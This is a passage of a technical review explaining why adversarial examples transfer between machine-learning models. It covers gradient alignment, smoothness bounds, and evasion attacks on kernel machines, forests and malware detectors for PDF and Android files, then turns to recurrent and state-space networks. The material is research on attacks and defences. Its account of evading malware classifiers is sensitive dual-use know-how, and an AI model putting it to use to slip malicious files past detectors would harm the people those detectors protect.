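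Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea by changing the substitute. Most modern image networks get their non-linearity from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Guo and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a CIFAR-10 image network and retrained it for varying lengths of time. They also tried leaving the network unchanged and computing its output as usual, but calculating the gradient as if those ReLUs weren't there.

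The second method changes what the attacker learns about inactive units. If a ReLU receives −0.1, its output is zero and its true gradient is zero, so the attacker gets no sign that raising its input by 0.2 would switch it on. The linear backward pass does give that sign. These are the rates at which attacks on the substitute misled one of the targets, a wide residual network, with each pixel changed by at most 3% of its range:

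| Gradient used by the attacker | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 39.52% | 64.32% |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | 28.70% | 76.70% |
| ReLUs removed, best amount of retraining | 55.38% | 91.36% |
| Original network, linear backward pass | 55.64% | 91.60% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the linear backward pass raised the average transfer rate over five targets from 38.64% to 75.53% when the attack could change pixels by up to 5% of their range. The attack already fooled the substitute every time, so the whole improvement was in transfer.

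Guo and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially verified", which seems right. Removing ReLUs without retraining made the one-step attack worse. They attribute this to the substitute's poor accuracy, which makes its gradients unlike the target's. The experiment also changed only the substitute, and the targets became easier to fool while keeping all of their own non-linearity. This shows that ignoring some of the substitute's non-linearity gives a direction that works better against other networks, which would make sense if that non-linearity is peculiar to the substitute.

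There is also direct evidence against a literal reading of the hypothesis. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* counted the separate linear pieces on the line between an image and its adversarial version, and found that networks were less linear in that direction than in a random one. It also found that more robust networks tend to be more linear, the opposite of what one would expect if linearity were the whole cause of vulnerability. However, a line can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ, so the count rules out exact linearity but not a shared overall slope.

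### How far apart the decision boundaries are

Another way to explain transfer is to measure the gap between the models' decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved an input in a fixed direction and recorded how far it went before each model's answer changed. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction. An adversarial example transfers if it crosses the substitute's boundary by more than this gap.

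Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits and Android malware. They measured distances to the models' decision boundaries along adversarial directions, random directions, and directions towards a real example of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first one. But when the support vector machine was the substitute, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger. They attribute this to the support vector machine's use of a separate classifier to distinguish each of the ten digits from the rest. The target's curvature can't be the reason, since one of the targets was logistic regression, whose boundaries are linear.

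Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, moved the decision boundary surprisingly little. In adversarial directions, the boundaries of two ordinary digit networks were 0.32 apart on average, and this distance rose to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. The first network's boundary was 1.64 from the input, so on average a change of about 2.27 was enough to cross both boundaries, well within the length of 5 that the attack allowed.

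A large perturbation budget makes precise alignment with the target's gradient unnecessary. If the loss is linear, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.2 to the gradient and ε = 5 raises the loss as much as a perfectly aligned one with ε = 1. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most 1/α² orthogonal directions can each achieve a fraction α of the largest possible rise, which allows 25 directions for α = 0.2. On their digit networks, they found an average of about 44 orthogonal directions that fooled the substitute, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about two of 15 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

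### When transfer is guaranteed, and a task where it fails

Tramèr and colleagues also looked for conditions on the data that guarantee transfer. They considered a perturbation that is computed without a model and shifts each input in the direction from its own class's average image to the other class's. An accurate linear classifier generally has to respond to this shift, because much of what it learns is the difference between the two averages.

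A non-linear classifier can be described as a linear one that works on transformed features, φ(x). It will respond to the same shift if φ roughly preserves the shift's direction. To make this exact, they split the change in features into a part along the line between the classes' average features and a part at right angles to it:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · d + β · d⊥

where r is the shift, d is half the difference between the average features, and d⊥ is a direction of equal length at right angles to d. If the shift moves features far enough towards the other class relative to the sideways part β, and the classifier's final weights line up well enough with d, the theorem guarantees that some shifted inputs will fool it. The guarantee is only that the probability is above zero.

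They tested this on 3s and 7s:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the condition on φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

A shift that does not depend on the models' weights lowered the accuracy of two non-linear models to near or below the 50% expected from guessing. The convolutional network was more robust, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits even though it did not meet the condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

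They then built a task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, both models were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model can compute it. If the possible sign patterns are equally common within each class, each pixel averages zero in both classes, so the linear model can't learn anything from them.

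Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one with the usual attack and the quadratic one by changing the sign of the central product. Neither attack transferred to the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

Both experiments used the same two types of model, so the quadratic model's ability to represent curved boundaries can't by itself explain the failure. Transfer also failed in both directions, including when the target was the linear model. It failed because the data contained a signal that only one of the models could use. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has this property.

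*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found a related failure in ordinary image classifiers. Attacks on the pixels transferred between classifiers, as usual, but attacks that perturbed the numbers inside one of a network's layers could make that network fail with little or no transfer to others. The transfer that did occur peaked at the first layer tested, the one closest to the pixels. Two classifiers receive the same pixels in the same order, but the tenth number in one network's middle layer need not mean the same as the tenth in another's. Gradient alignment assumes that the models share a set of input features, which they do not when the attack is on an internal layer.

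### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Later theory combines alignment and curvature in a single bound on the transfer rate. *TRS* (2021) calls a model β-smooth if moving the input by one unit of length never changes its loss gradient by more than β. A linear model in this sense has β = 0. For targeted attacks, the paper proves that the transfer rate is at most

(average loss of substitute + average loss of target) / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − βε²)

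where L is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class on an unaltered input, B is an upper limit on the size of both gradients, and s is the highest cosine between the gradients anywhere. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive.

Suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, L is 3, B is 2 and ε is 0.5. If β is 0 and the gradients are at right angles (s = 0), at most 7.7% of examples can transfer. If β is 4 instead, the limit rises to 34%. If β is 5, the formula gives more than 200%, so it no longer limits how many examples can transfer.

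Orthogonal gradients guarantee low transfer only when the models are also smooth. Two jagged boundaries can run very close together while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. *TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer, which rises with gradient alignment and weakens as curvature (β) grows. More curvature therefore widens the gap between the two bounds, so comparing gradients guarantees less about whether an attack will transfer to a strongly curved target, but this doesn't imply that the attack will fail.

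The paper used the theory to train groups of networks that vote on the answer, and tested them with white-box attacks, which have full knowledge of the whole group. Training the members only to have dissimilar gradients left the group with 0% accuracy on digits under one standard attack. Adding a penalty on large gradients around each input, which makes the models smoother, raised this to 93%. Because the attack was white-box, this result is more evidence about the defence than a measurement of transfer, but it agrees with the theory that dissimilar gradients alone are not enough.

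For an attacker choosing a substitute, smoothness and similarity can conflict. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied why substitutes with mild adversarial training transfer better than ordinary ones, while strong adversarial training makes them worse again. They measured smoothness by σ, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, averaged over inputs. If an input sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε². Training a model to withstand such changes therefore reduces σ.

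Zhang and colleagues found that σ dropped steeply under mild adversarial training and then levelled off, while the similarity between the substitute's gradients and the target's kept declining. They suggest that mild training helps because it makes the substitute much smoother with only a small loss of similarity, while stronger training keeps reducing similarity but adds little smoothness. They think similarity declines because adversarial training trains the substitute on images unlike those the target was trained on. To check, they altered the training data in other ways, such as blending pairs of images, and found that this generally reduced similarity too. In one CIFAR-10 test, the heaviest blending cut untargeted transfer from 79.9% to 31.3%.

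The same experiments weaken the rule that simpler, smoother substitutes are better. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less than fully certain, made substitutes smoother, but transfer in that test fell to about 50%. Zhang and colleagues also compared a penalty on the input gradient with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The penalty produced smoother models, but sharpness-aware minimisation transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it transferred worse in 11 of 12. They got their best results by combining methods that favour smoothness with methods that favour similarity.

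Recent studies disagree about how far this advice extends. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, reproduced the peak at mild robustness. On ImageNet, their adversarially trained substitute misled four targets 76.0% of the time on average, against 44.0% for an ordinary one. The order reversed on CIFAR-10, where two adversarially trained substitutes reached 29.1% and 24.9% and an ordinary one reached 83.9%. They also tested randomly resizing the image during the attack, a common way to improve transfer. This raised the ordinary ImageNet substitute's rate to 58.6% but lowered the robust one's to 65.7%. They tentatively suggest that resizing averages out noise in the gradient but also shifts its direction, and that a robust model has little noise to remove.

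*Defense That Attacks* attributes the success of adversarially trained substitutes to the features they use. Tracing their answers back to individual pixels showed that these models rely more on meaningful parts of the image, and changes to those parts would affect many different classifiers. The smoothness explanation could still hold, since adversarial training could change both a model's smoothness and the features it uses, and pixel maps alone can't separate the two effects.

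*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relation between a substitute's robustness and transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack and divided them into ten bands. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because the overall correlation can be close to zero if transfer first rises and then falls as robustness increases. A set of only defended models may also contain few of the mildly robust ones for which Zhang and colleagues found the benefit.

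## Transfer to kernel machines, neural networks and trees

The belief that non-linear classifiers are hard to evade predates research on fooling deep networks. Biggio and Roli recall that researchers had known since 2004 how to evade linear spam filters by changing the words with the largest weights, and that non-linear classifiers were gaining a reputation for being safer. An experiment on PDF files in 2013 seemed to confirm this belief.

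### A detector that seemed immune

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a malware detector that ignores what a PDF file contains and looks at how it is organised. Each feature records whether a particular structural path, a route through the document's tree of objects, occurs in the file. They tested two kinds of support vector machine (SVM) on these features. The linear one gives each path a weight. The other uses an RBF kernel, and its score is

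f(x) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ ‖x − x_i‖²) + b

where the x_i are stored training files, y_i is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one, training sets the weights α_i and the constant b, and γ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. A positive score means "malicious".

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the whole detector but can only add to a file. Adding the paths with the most negative weights worked against the linear SVM but not against the RBF one, so a second attack copied all the paths from the benign file that the SVM was most confident about into each of 5,000 malicious files. This got about half of the files past the linear SVM. Against the RBF SVM, the number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, though two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.

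The same additions can affect a linear SVM and an RBF SVM differently. Suppose a malicious file has 100 paths that a benign file lacks, and the benign file has 60 that the malicious one lacks. If a linear SVM gives each of the 100 a weight of 0.01 and each of the 60 a weight of −0.02, the combined file scores 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and evades detection. An RBF SVM that has stored only these two files, with equal weights and b = 0, still gives the combined file a positive score, because it differs from the malicious file in 60 features and from the benign file in 100. Copying a benign file with 140 paths that the malicious one lacks would have reversed the result. Šrndić and Laskov copied only one benign file, so their SVM withstood that disguise but might not withstand others.

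They attributed the SVM's robustness to the kernel's non-linear transformation, which they thought was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli call this hypothesis wrong because the attack suited linear classifiers. The SVM's resistance to it is not evidence that the SVM would withstand attacks designed for non-linear classifiers. The 0.025% isn't a transfer rate, since nobody trained a substitute.

### Following the gradient

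Šrndić and Laskov were soon among the co-authors of a reply. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used the gradient of the score to choose what to add. In an RBF SVM, each stored file contributes

−2γ α_i y_i exp(−γ ‖x − x_i‖²) (x − x_i)

to that gradient. An attacker who knows the SVM can add up these terms, take a step that lowers the score, and calculate the gradient again, without ever inverting the kernel's transformation.

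The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, with counts of about 100 keywords as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file. Almost every malicious file got past the linear SVM after 5 to 10 additions. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and a neural network with one hidden layer seemed harder still.

Much of the network's advantage came from the attack stopping early. The network's output g comes from a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). At the decision boundary, g is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. For a file scored at 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. The attack stops when a step barely changes the score, so for most malicious files it stopped after a few steps. The network may have been easy to fool if the attack had continued a little further.

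Biggio and colleagues got around this by combining the gradient with a term that pulls the file towards known benign files. This slowed attacks on the linear SVM, because they no longer took the most direct route. But it significantly raised the evasion rate against an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel, and helped even more against neural networks.

They also ran the attack using substitutes of the same type as the target, each trained on 100 files that the target had labelled. These attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge, and training the substitutes on true labels worked about as well as using the target's labels. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

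### When a kernel machine's scores go flat

An RBF SVM can also have flat regions, and their extent depends on γ. For two images 6 units apart, the kernel's similarity is exp(−0.36) = 0.70 when γ is 0.01, but only about 0.00000002 when γ is 0.5. With a large γ, most inputs have almost no similarity to any stored example, so the score hardly changes when the input changes.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured the effect with white-box attacks on SVMs that tell handwritten 3s from 4s, allowing 30 steps per image:

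| γ | Accuracy on ordinary digits | 3s misclassified as 4s | 4s misclassified as 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The same attack succeeded every time against linear SVMs. Raising γ seems to buy a great deal of robustness at no cost in accuracy.

With all ten digits, however, most of that robustness disappeared when Han and Rubinstein changed the attack. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the correct class's score but may lower the others too. Suppose an image scores 0.8 for its own class and 0.4 for the runner-up. Halving both scores takes 0.4 off the top one without changing the answer, whereas moving them to 0.7 and 0.75 takes off only 0.1 and changes it. Han and Rubinstein therefore followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. Against ten-class SVMs with γ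 = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, while the average size of the successful changes stayed about the same.

On a second digit dataset, the new attack raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%, apparently because the runner-up class always had a negative score there. The attack also doesn't apply when there are only two classes, so it can't be used to tell whether the SVMs in the table were robust or just hard to attack with gradient descent.

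Because scores are flat far from the training data, one possible defence is to reject any input that lies too far from known examples. Biggio and Roli describe a test of this on a robot's vision system, where an SVM classifies objects using features from inside a deep network. Rejection helped only against small changes to the image. Larger changes made the network's features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's chosen class, even though the picture still didn't look like that object. Rejection failed in those cases because a kernel machine can only measure distance in the features it receives.

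### The cross-technique matrix

The best-known comparison across different kinds of classifier comes from the study in which Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 handwritten digits, crafted adversarial examples on each, and recorded how often each of the others misclassified them. They also tested the examples on an ensemble in which all five vote.

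For a fair comparison, they tuned the attacks so that the total pixel change was about equal, averaging 11.5%. For the network, logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, they used Goodfellow's one-step attack with ε = 0.25. They couldn't tune the decision tree attack, which finds a nearby leaf that gives a different answer and changes only the features that lead there, so its changes averaged 1.05%.

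The neural network was the most resistant target, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model they were crafted on. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying 47.20% to 89.29%. The linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, the tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%.

The most resistant and the most vulnerable targets were both non-linear, so these results don't support a simple rule that non-linear targets resist transfer. The low end of the network's range may be partly due to the examples crafted on the tree, which were changed only about a tenth as much as the others. The matrix also includes examples tested on the model they were crafted on. If the network's reported range includes that case, even an attacker using the network's own gradient fooled it at most 38.27% of the time.

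A single-step attack could plausibly be that weak. Papernot and colleagues note that the step that is optimal against logistic regression is only an approximation against a neural network. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 changes the image by a total distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. In the small digit network that Tramèr and colleagues measured, the boundary was on average 1.64 away in adversarial directions. A step about four times longer than needed does no harm against a linear classifier, but against a curved one the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens 7 units away. Taking many steps helps, as it did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

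The network's resistance also depended on the set-up. In another test, Papernot and colleagues trained five networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits and raised ε to 0.3. At that setting, nearly every example fooled the network it was crafted on, and each network misclassified at least 49% of the examples crafted on the others. Five logistic-regression models each misclassified more than 94% of the examples crafted on the others.

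### Linear, non-linear and complex targets

Demontis and colleagues used a stronger attack, with many steps and, for non-linear models, a second starting point. They trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a different 5,900 for each substitute, with no queries to the target. The linear classifiers were SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression, which fits its weights by least squares. The non-linear ones were RBF SVMs and neural networks, with random forests as additional targets. They trained a strongly regularised version and a more complex version of each classifier, with similar accuracy. They then repeated the study on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 features to a malicious app but could not remove any.

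Both tasks showed the same pattern. Non-linear targets tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. Within each algorithm, the more complex target was more vulnerable to white-box attacks. Examples crafted on simpler substitutes transferred better on average, even when the substitutes had only a fifth of the training data.

The two findings about complexity are very consistent across runs. Demontis and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and counted how often the simple and complex versions came out in the expected order. If the order were random, all ten runs would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, and at least nine would agree with probability 0.02. On digits, every algorithm had a p-value below 0.01 for both findings, so all ten runs must have agreed. The same was true on DREBIN, except for logistic-regression and neural-network substitutes, where the p-value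 was 0.02, which corresponds to nine runs agreeing.

It may seem contradictory that non-linear targets are safer while complex ones are more vulnerable, since a non-linear model is usually the more flexible. But the finding about complexity compares two versions of one algorithm, and regularisation can matter as much as the choice of kernel. For two of the digits, Demontis and colleagues report the smallest change, measured by its total length, that got past each SVM:

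| | Linear SVM, simple | Linear SVM, complex | RBF SVM, simple | RBF SVM, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 1.70 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Another digit | 2.35 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 2.65 |

The complex linear SVM was the easiest to evade in both rows. On one of the digits, however, the simple linear SVM was harder to evade than either RBF SVM. Two images can't establish a general ranking, but they show that a well-regularised linear classifier isn't always easier to evade than a non-linear one.

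A linear example shows why complexity makes a target weaker and a substitute worse. Suppose an input has one informative feature and 100 others that are almost pure noise. A simple, strongly regularised classifier gives the informative feature a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so its gradient has length 1. A complex, weakly regularised classifier also gives each noise feature a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, because of chance patterns in its training data. Its gradient has length √(1 + 100 × 0.04) = 2.24. If the noise features average zero and vary little, both classifiers give a typical input the same score, say 2, and are about equally accurate. But an attacker who knows the weights must move the input by 2 to fool the simple classifier and only 0.89 to fool the complex one.

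Now suppose the attacker has to use a substitute. Another weakly regularised classifier, trained on different data, will have its own accidental weights, unrelated to the target's. A step of length 1 lowers the complex target's score by the following amounts:

| How the attacker chose the step | Cosine with the target's gradient | Fall in the complex target's score |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own weights | 1 | 2.24 |
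| A simple substitute | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Another complex substitute | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The step computed on the simple substitute also lowers a simple target's score by exactly 1.00. The accidental weights therefore make the target weaker only against an attacker who knows them. In a substitute, they put most of the step into changes that do little to lower the target's score.

In a non-linear classifier, the direction that helps an attacker evade detection varies between inputs and can become less effective as the attack changes the input. A non-linear target can therefore be harder to evade than a comparable linear one, even though relaxing its regularisation can make it easier to evade.

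### How much of the gap is a failure of transfer

Non-linear targets also resisted white-box attacks in these experiments, so the ratio of transfer rate to white-box rate is a better guide here than the transfer rate alone.

Han and Rubinstein's results allow a rough calculation. They trained five RBF SVMs (γ = 0.5) on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used each to attack the others. They did the same with linear SVMs, and also tested the RBF SVMs' adversarial examples on an RBF network. The white-box figure for that network comes from the better of their two attacks.

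| Target | Substitute | White-box success | Transfer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Linear SVM | 100% | 54–71% | 0.54–0.71 |
| RBF SVM | RBF SVM | 100% | 65.0–72.4% | 0.65–0.72 |
| RBF network | RBF SVM | 79.9% | 61.3–69.1% | 0.77–0.86 |

The non-linear kernel did not make transfer worse. The transfer rates are somewhat generous, because the substitute altered each digit 15 times and an attack counted as a success if the target misclassified the digit after any of those changes. This may help explain why the linear SVMs were fooled more often here than in Papernot's tests, where Han and Rubinstein put the transfer rate at around 40%. But the same rule applied to the linear and RBF SVMs, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them much.

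A weak white-box attack can also badly distort the ratio. With ordinary gradient descent, the white-box rate against these RBF SVMs was only about 24%, which would have made the ratio almost 3 and implied that an attacker did better without access to the target than with it. Demontis and colleagues found ratios above 1 in some poisoning experiments and note that others have seen the same in evasion. They explain that a smooth substitute can lead the attacker to a better solution than the target's own irregular gradient does.

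The PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues is consistent with this. Against RBF SVMs and neural networks, attacks using substitutes did nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge, so the ratio was close to 1, even though these targets were harder to evade than a linear SVM. In these cases, most of the gap between linear and non-linear targets came from resistance to the attack itself, and a better attack removed some of that resistance.

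The substitutes in these two studies were of the same type as the target or a closely related one. Demontis and colleagues also paired unrelated types, and found that the ratio of transfer to white-box error rose significantly with gradient alignment. A mismatch between models therefore makes the attack less effective, but it can occur between two linear models as well as between a linear and a non-linear one.

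All of these models are small. In the 2026 studies of larger image networks, average transfer rates range from under 10% for one attack on Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors to about 75% for Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained ImageNet substitute. These larger networks are all strongly non-linear, so non-linearity alone can't explain the difference.

### Why forests fell to one attack and resisted another

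Demontis and colleagues got opposite results on their two tasks when they attacked random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. On digits, examples crafted on most other models fooled the forests even when the changes were small. On Android apps, the forests were much more robust.

The trees' thresholds explain the first result. One tree classified an image as "8" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as "9" otherwise. The attack changed the tree's classification by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such thresholds are common because the training algorithm picks them from values that occur in the data. If a pixel is usually black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can end up very close to black or white. An attack that limits only the total length of the change usually alters almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to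 cross a threshold somewhere in every tree. The same weakness probably explains why the single tree did so badly in Papernot's matrix, where most of the attacks changed pixels all over the image.

On DREBIN the attacker could change only a few features. Suppose each of the forest's 30 trees checks 20 features to classify an app, and the attacker adds 30 features chosen at random from the 5,000. The chance that a given tree checks none of them is (1 − 30/5,000)²⁰, or about 89%. On average only three or four trees would check an added feature, but the attacker needs about half of the 30 to misclassify the app. Real attacks do better because the attacker tends to change informative features, which the trees are also more likely to check. But they still reach far fewer trees than attacks on digits, where every tree checks altered pixels.

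The forests' robustness on DREBIN may be largely due to attacks failing to transfer. Demontis and colleagues ran no white-box attack on the forests, since their method needs a gradient and trees have none. Šrndić and Laskov, who could read their PDF detector's decision tree, found a feature whose presence led the tree directly to a benign classification. Adding that one feature to a real malicious file made the tree misclassify it. They expected a forest to take more computation to evade but to have the same underlying weakness.

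## How recurrence changes what the attacker's gradient says

Unlike a decision tree, a recurrent network has an input gradient, but the gradient for an early item depends on everything the network computes after it. Two networks can process each new item in much the same way and still differ in which items in a sequence most affect their output.

### One factor for each later step

Backpropagation computes a network's gradients by starting from the loss and working backwards, multiplying the rates of change along the way. Backpropagation through time does the same for a recurrent network, after unrolling its loop into a deep feed-forward network that has one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. For the network h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t), the effect of item x_t on the final state h_T is

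∂h_T/∂x_t = (D_T W)(D_(T−1) W) ⋯ (D_(t+1) W) · D_t U

where D_s is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of tanh at each hidden unit at step s. The product has one factor of the form DW for each step after t. In a 20-step sequence, the last item has no such factors and the first has 19.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows when these products shrink. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so if W shrinks every state it multiplies, an item's effect falls exponentially with its distance from the end. The effect can grow only if W stretches some states, and even then small slopes can cancel the stretching. The paper uses this analysis to explain why recurrent networks are hard to train, but the same product also determines which items look worth changing to an attacker.

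### Two models that weigh time differently

Take a network with a single hidden unit, and let its state stay near zero, where the slope of tanh is about 1. If the recurrent weight is w, the effect of item x_t on the final state is proportional to w^(T−t). Let w be 0.9 in the substitute and 1.1 in the target. Over five steps, their gradients are proportional to

substitute: 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 1

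target: 1.46, 1.33, 1.21, 1.10, 1

The substitute gives most weight to recent items and the target to early ones, but the cosine between the two gradients is still 0.96. It falls quickly as the sequence gets longer:

| Steps | Effect of first item, substitute | Effect of first item, target | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 6.12 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 107 | 0.07 |
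| 100 | 0.00003 | 12,528 | 0.001 |

Under the linear approximation, an attacker with a cap on the total length of the perturbation would get 55% of the white-box gain over 20 steps and almost none of it over 100 steps.

The result is very different when the cap applies to each item separately. Every entry in both gradients is positive, so an attacker who uses only the signs raises every item by the full amount, exactly as a white-box attacker would, and the attack transfers perfectly at any length. The difference in how the two gradients weight early and late items weakens the attack only when the attacker has to choose where to use a limited budget. For instance, an attacker who can change just one item out of 20 would follow the substitute's gradient and pick the last, which has only 16% as much effect on the target as the first.

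Recurrence can also make the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients disagree. If the target's weight is −0.9, an item's effect changes sign at every step. Over 20 steps, a sign-based attack computed on a substitute with weight 0.9 would gain only a nineteenth of what a white-box attack would. With many hidden units, W can mix and reverse effects in more complicated ways.

### Saturation, gates and pooling

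The example assumes that the target's state stays near zero, but a weight of 1.1 tends to push it away. With no further input, a small positive state grows by about 10% a step until tanh flattens and the state settles near 0.5. The slope of tanh there is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the factor per step is 1.1 × 0.75, or about 0.83. The target now also gives more weight to recent items, and its cosine with the substitute over 20 steps rises back to 0.96.

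Because of saturation, the target can also settle at either 0.5 or −0.5, and a tiny change to an early item can decide which. Pascanu and colleagues describe crossing the boundary between regions that lead to different resting states as a cause of exploding gradients. The 0.9 substitute always returns to zero when its input stops, so its gradient contains no information about the target's boundary.

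An LSTM carries a separate cell state and multiplies it by a forget gate at each step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed that once the effects passing through the recurrent weights have died away, the forget gate controls how much of an early item's influence survives. Over 100 steps, a gate of 0.99 preserves 37% of that influence and a gate of 0.9 preserves 0.003%. The network computes its gates from the input, so the balance between early and late items can differ between sequences, and an attack that changes the input also changes the gates.

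How a classifier uses its states matters as much. The classifier in the example uses only the final state, but some classifiers average the states from all steps (mean pooling). With mean pooling, the cosine over 20 steps in the original example rises from 0.55 to 0.93, because an early item contributes to more of the averaged states than a later one, so both models give it more weight.

State-space models, a newer family that includes Mamba, update their state with a linear recurrence, h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + b_t(x_t). Most recent designs keep the entries of A_t between 0 and 1. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that, in these designs, an item's influence on a layer's output falls exponentially with distance, so such a layer can't behave like the 1.1 target. Influence can still fade at different rates in two such models,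 but the damage is limited. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the cosine between their gradients is 0.89 over 20 steps and levels off at 0.56 for very long sequences.

### What training does to the balance between early and late

Training sets recurrent weights such as 0.9 or 1.1, and two networks trained on the same task may end up with similar values. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found evidence of this in LSTMs, GRUs, another gated design and plain recurrent networks. They trained these networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, then searched for states that barely change without input.

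The states they found lay along a line. Positive and negative words pushed the network's state in opposite directions along it, and neutral words barely moved it. In the LSTM they examined most closely, an effect along this line lasted for about 1,000 words, which implies that it was multiplied by about 0.999 at each step. The reviews averaged about 175 words, so a word had nearly the same effect wherever it appeared. If another network had a factor of 0.995, the cosine between the two networks' time profiles over 175 steps would still be 0.98. Nearly all the designs and datasets showed the same mechanism, though one plain network oscillated instead.

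These networks mostly counted positive and negative words. On IMDB film reviews, logistic regression on word counts was 88.5% accurate, slightly better than all four recurrent designs, which ranged from 86.9% to 88.0%. On a task like this, a recurrent target may differ little from a linear model that ignores word order, so its memory is a poor reason to expect attacks not to transfer. But a linear approximation of the LSTM was off by around 10% at each step, and the errors accumulated until it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did.

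Results on other tasks are less reassuring. Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial sequences of 100 steps in which only one stretch carried information about the class. When that stretch was in the middle, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate, but its input gradient had almost no overlap with the informative steps. (When it was in the first 30 steps, accuracy was only 53.4%, so a poor gradient there may just mean that the LSTM had failed to learn.) *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports that a different training procedure, saliency guided training, removed the bias towards late steps in a similar experiment. Even a substitute with the target's exact design could therefore have a gradient that is distributed differently across time steps if the attacker trained it differently.

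In Mamba, Wang, Cai and colleagues measured the exponential fading directly, both before and throughout training. They also trained several models to classify small photographs presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and added random noise to either the first or the last 32:

| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Noise in last 32 pixels | Noise in first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
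| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
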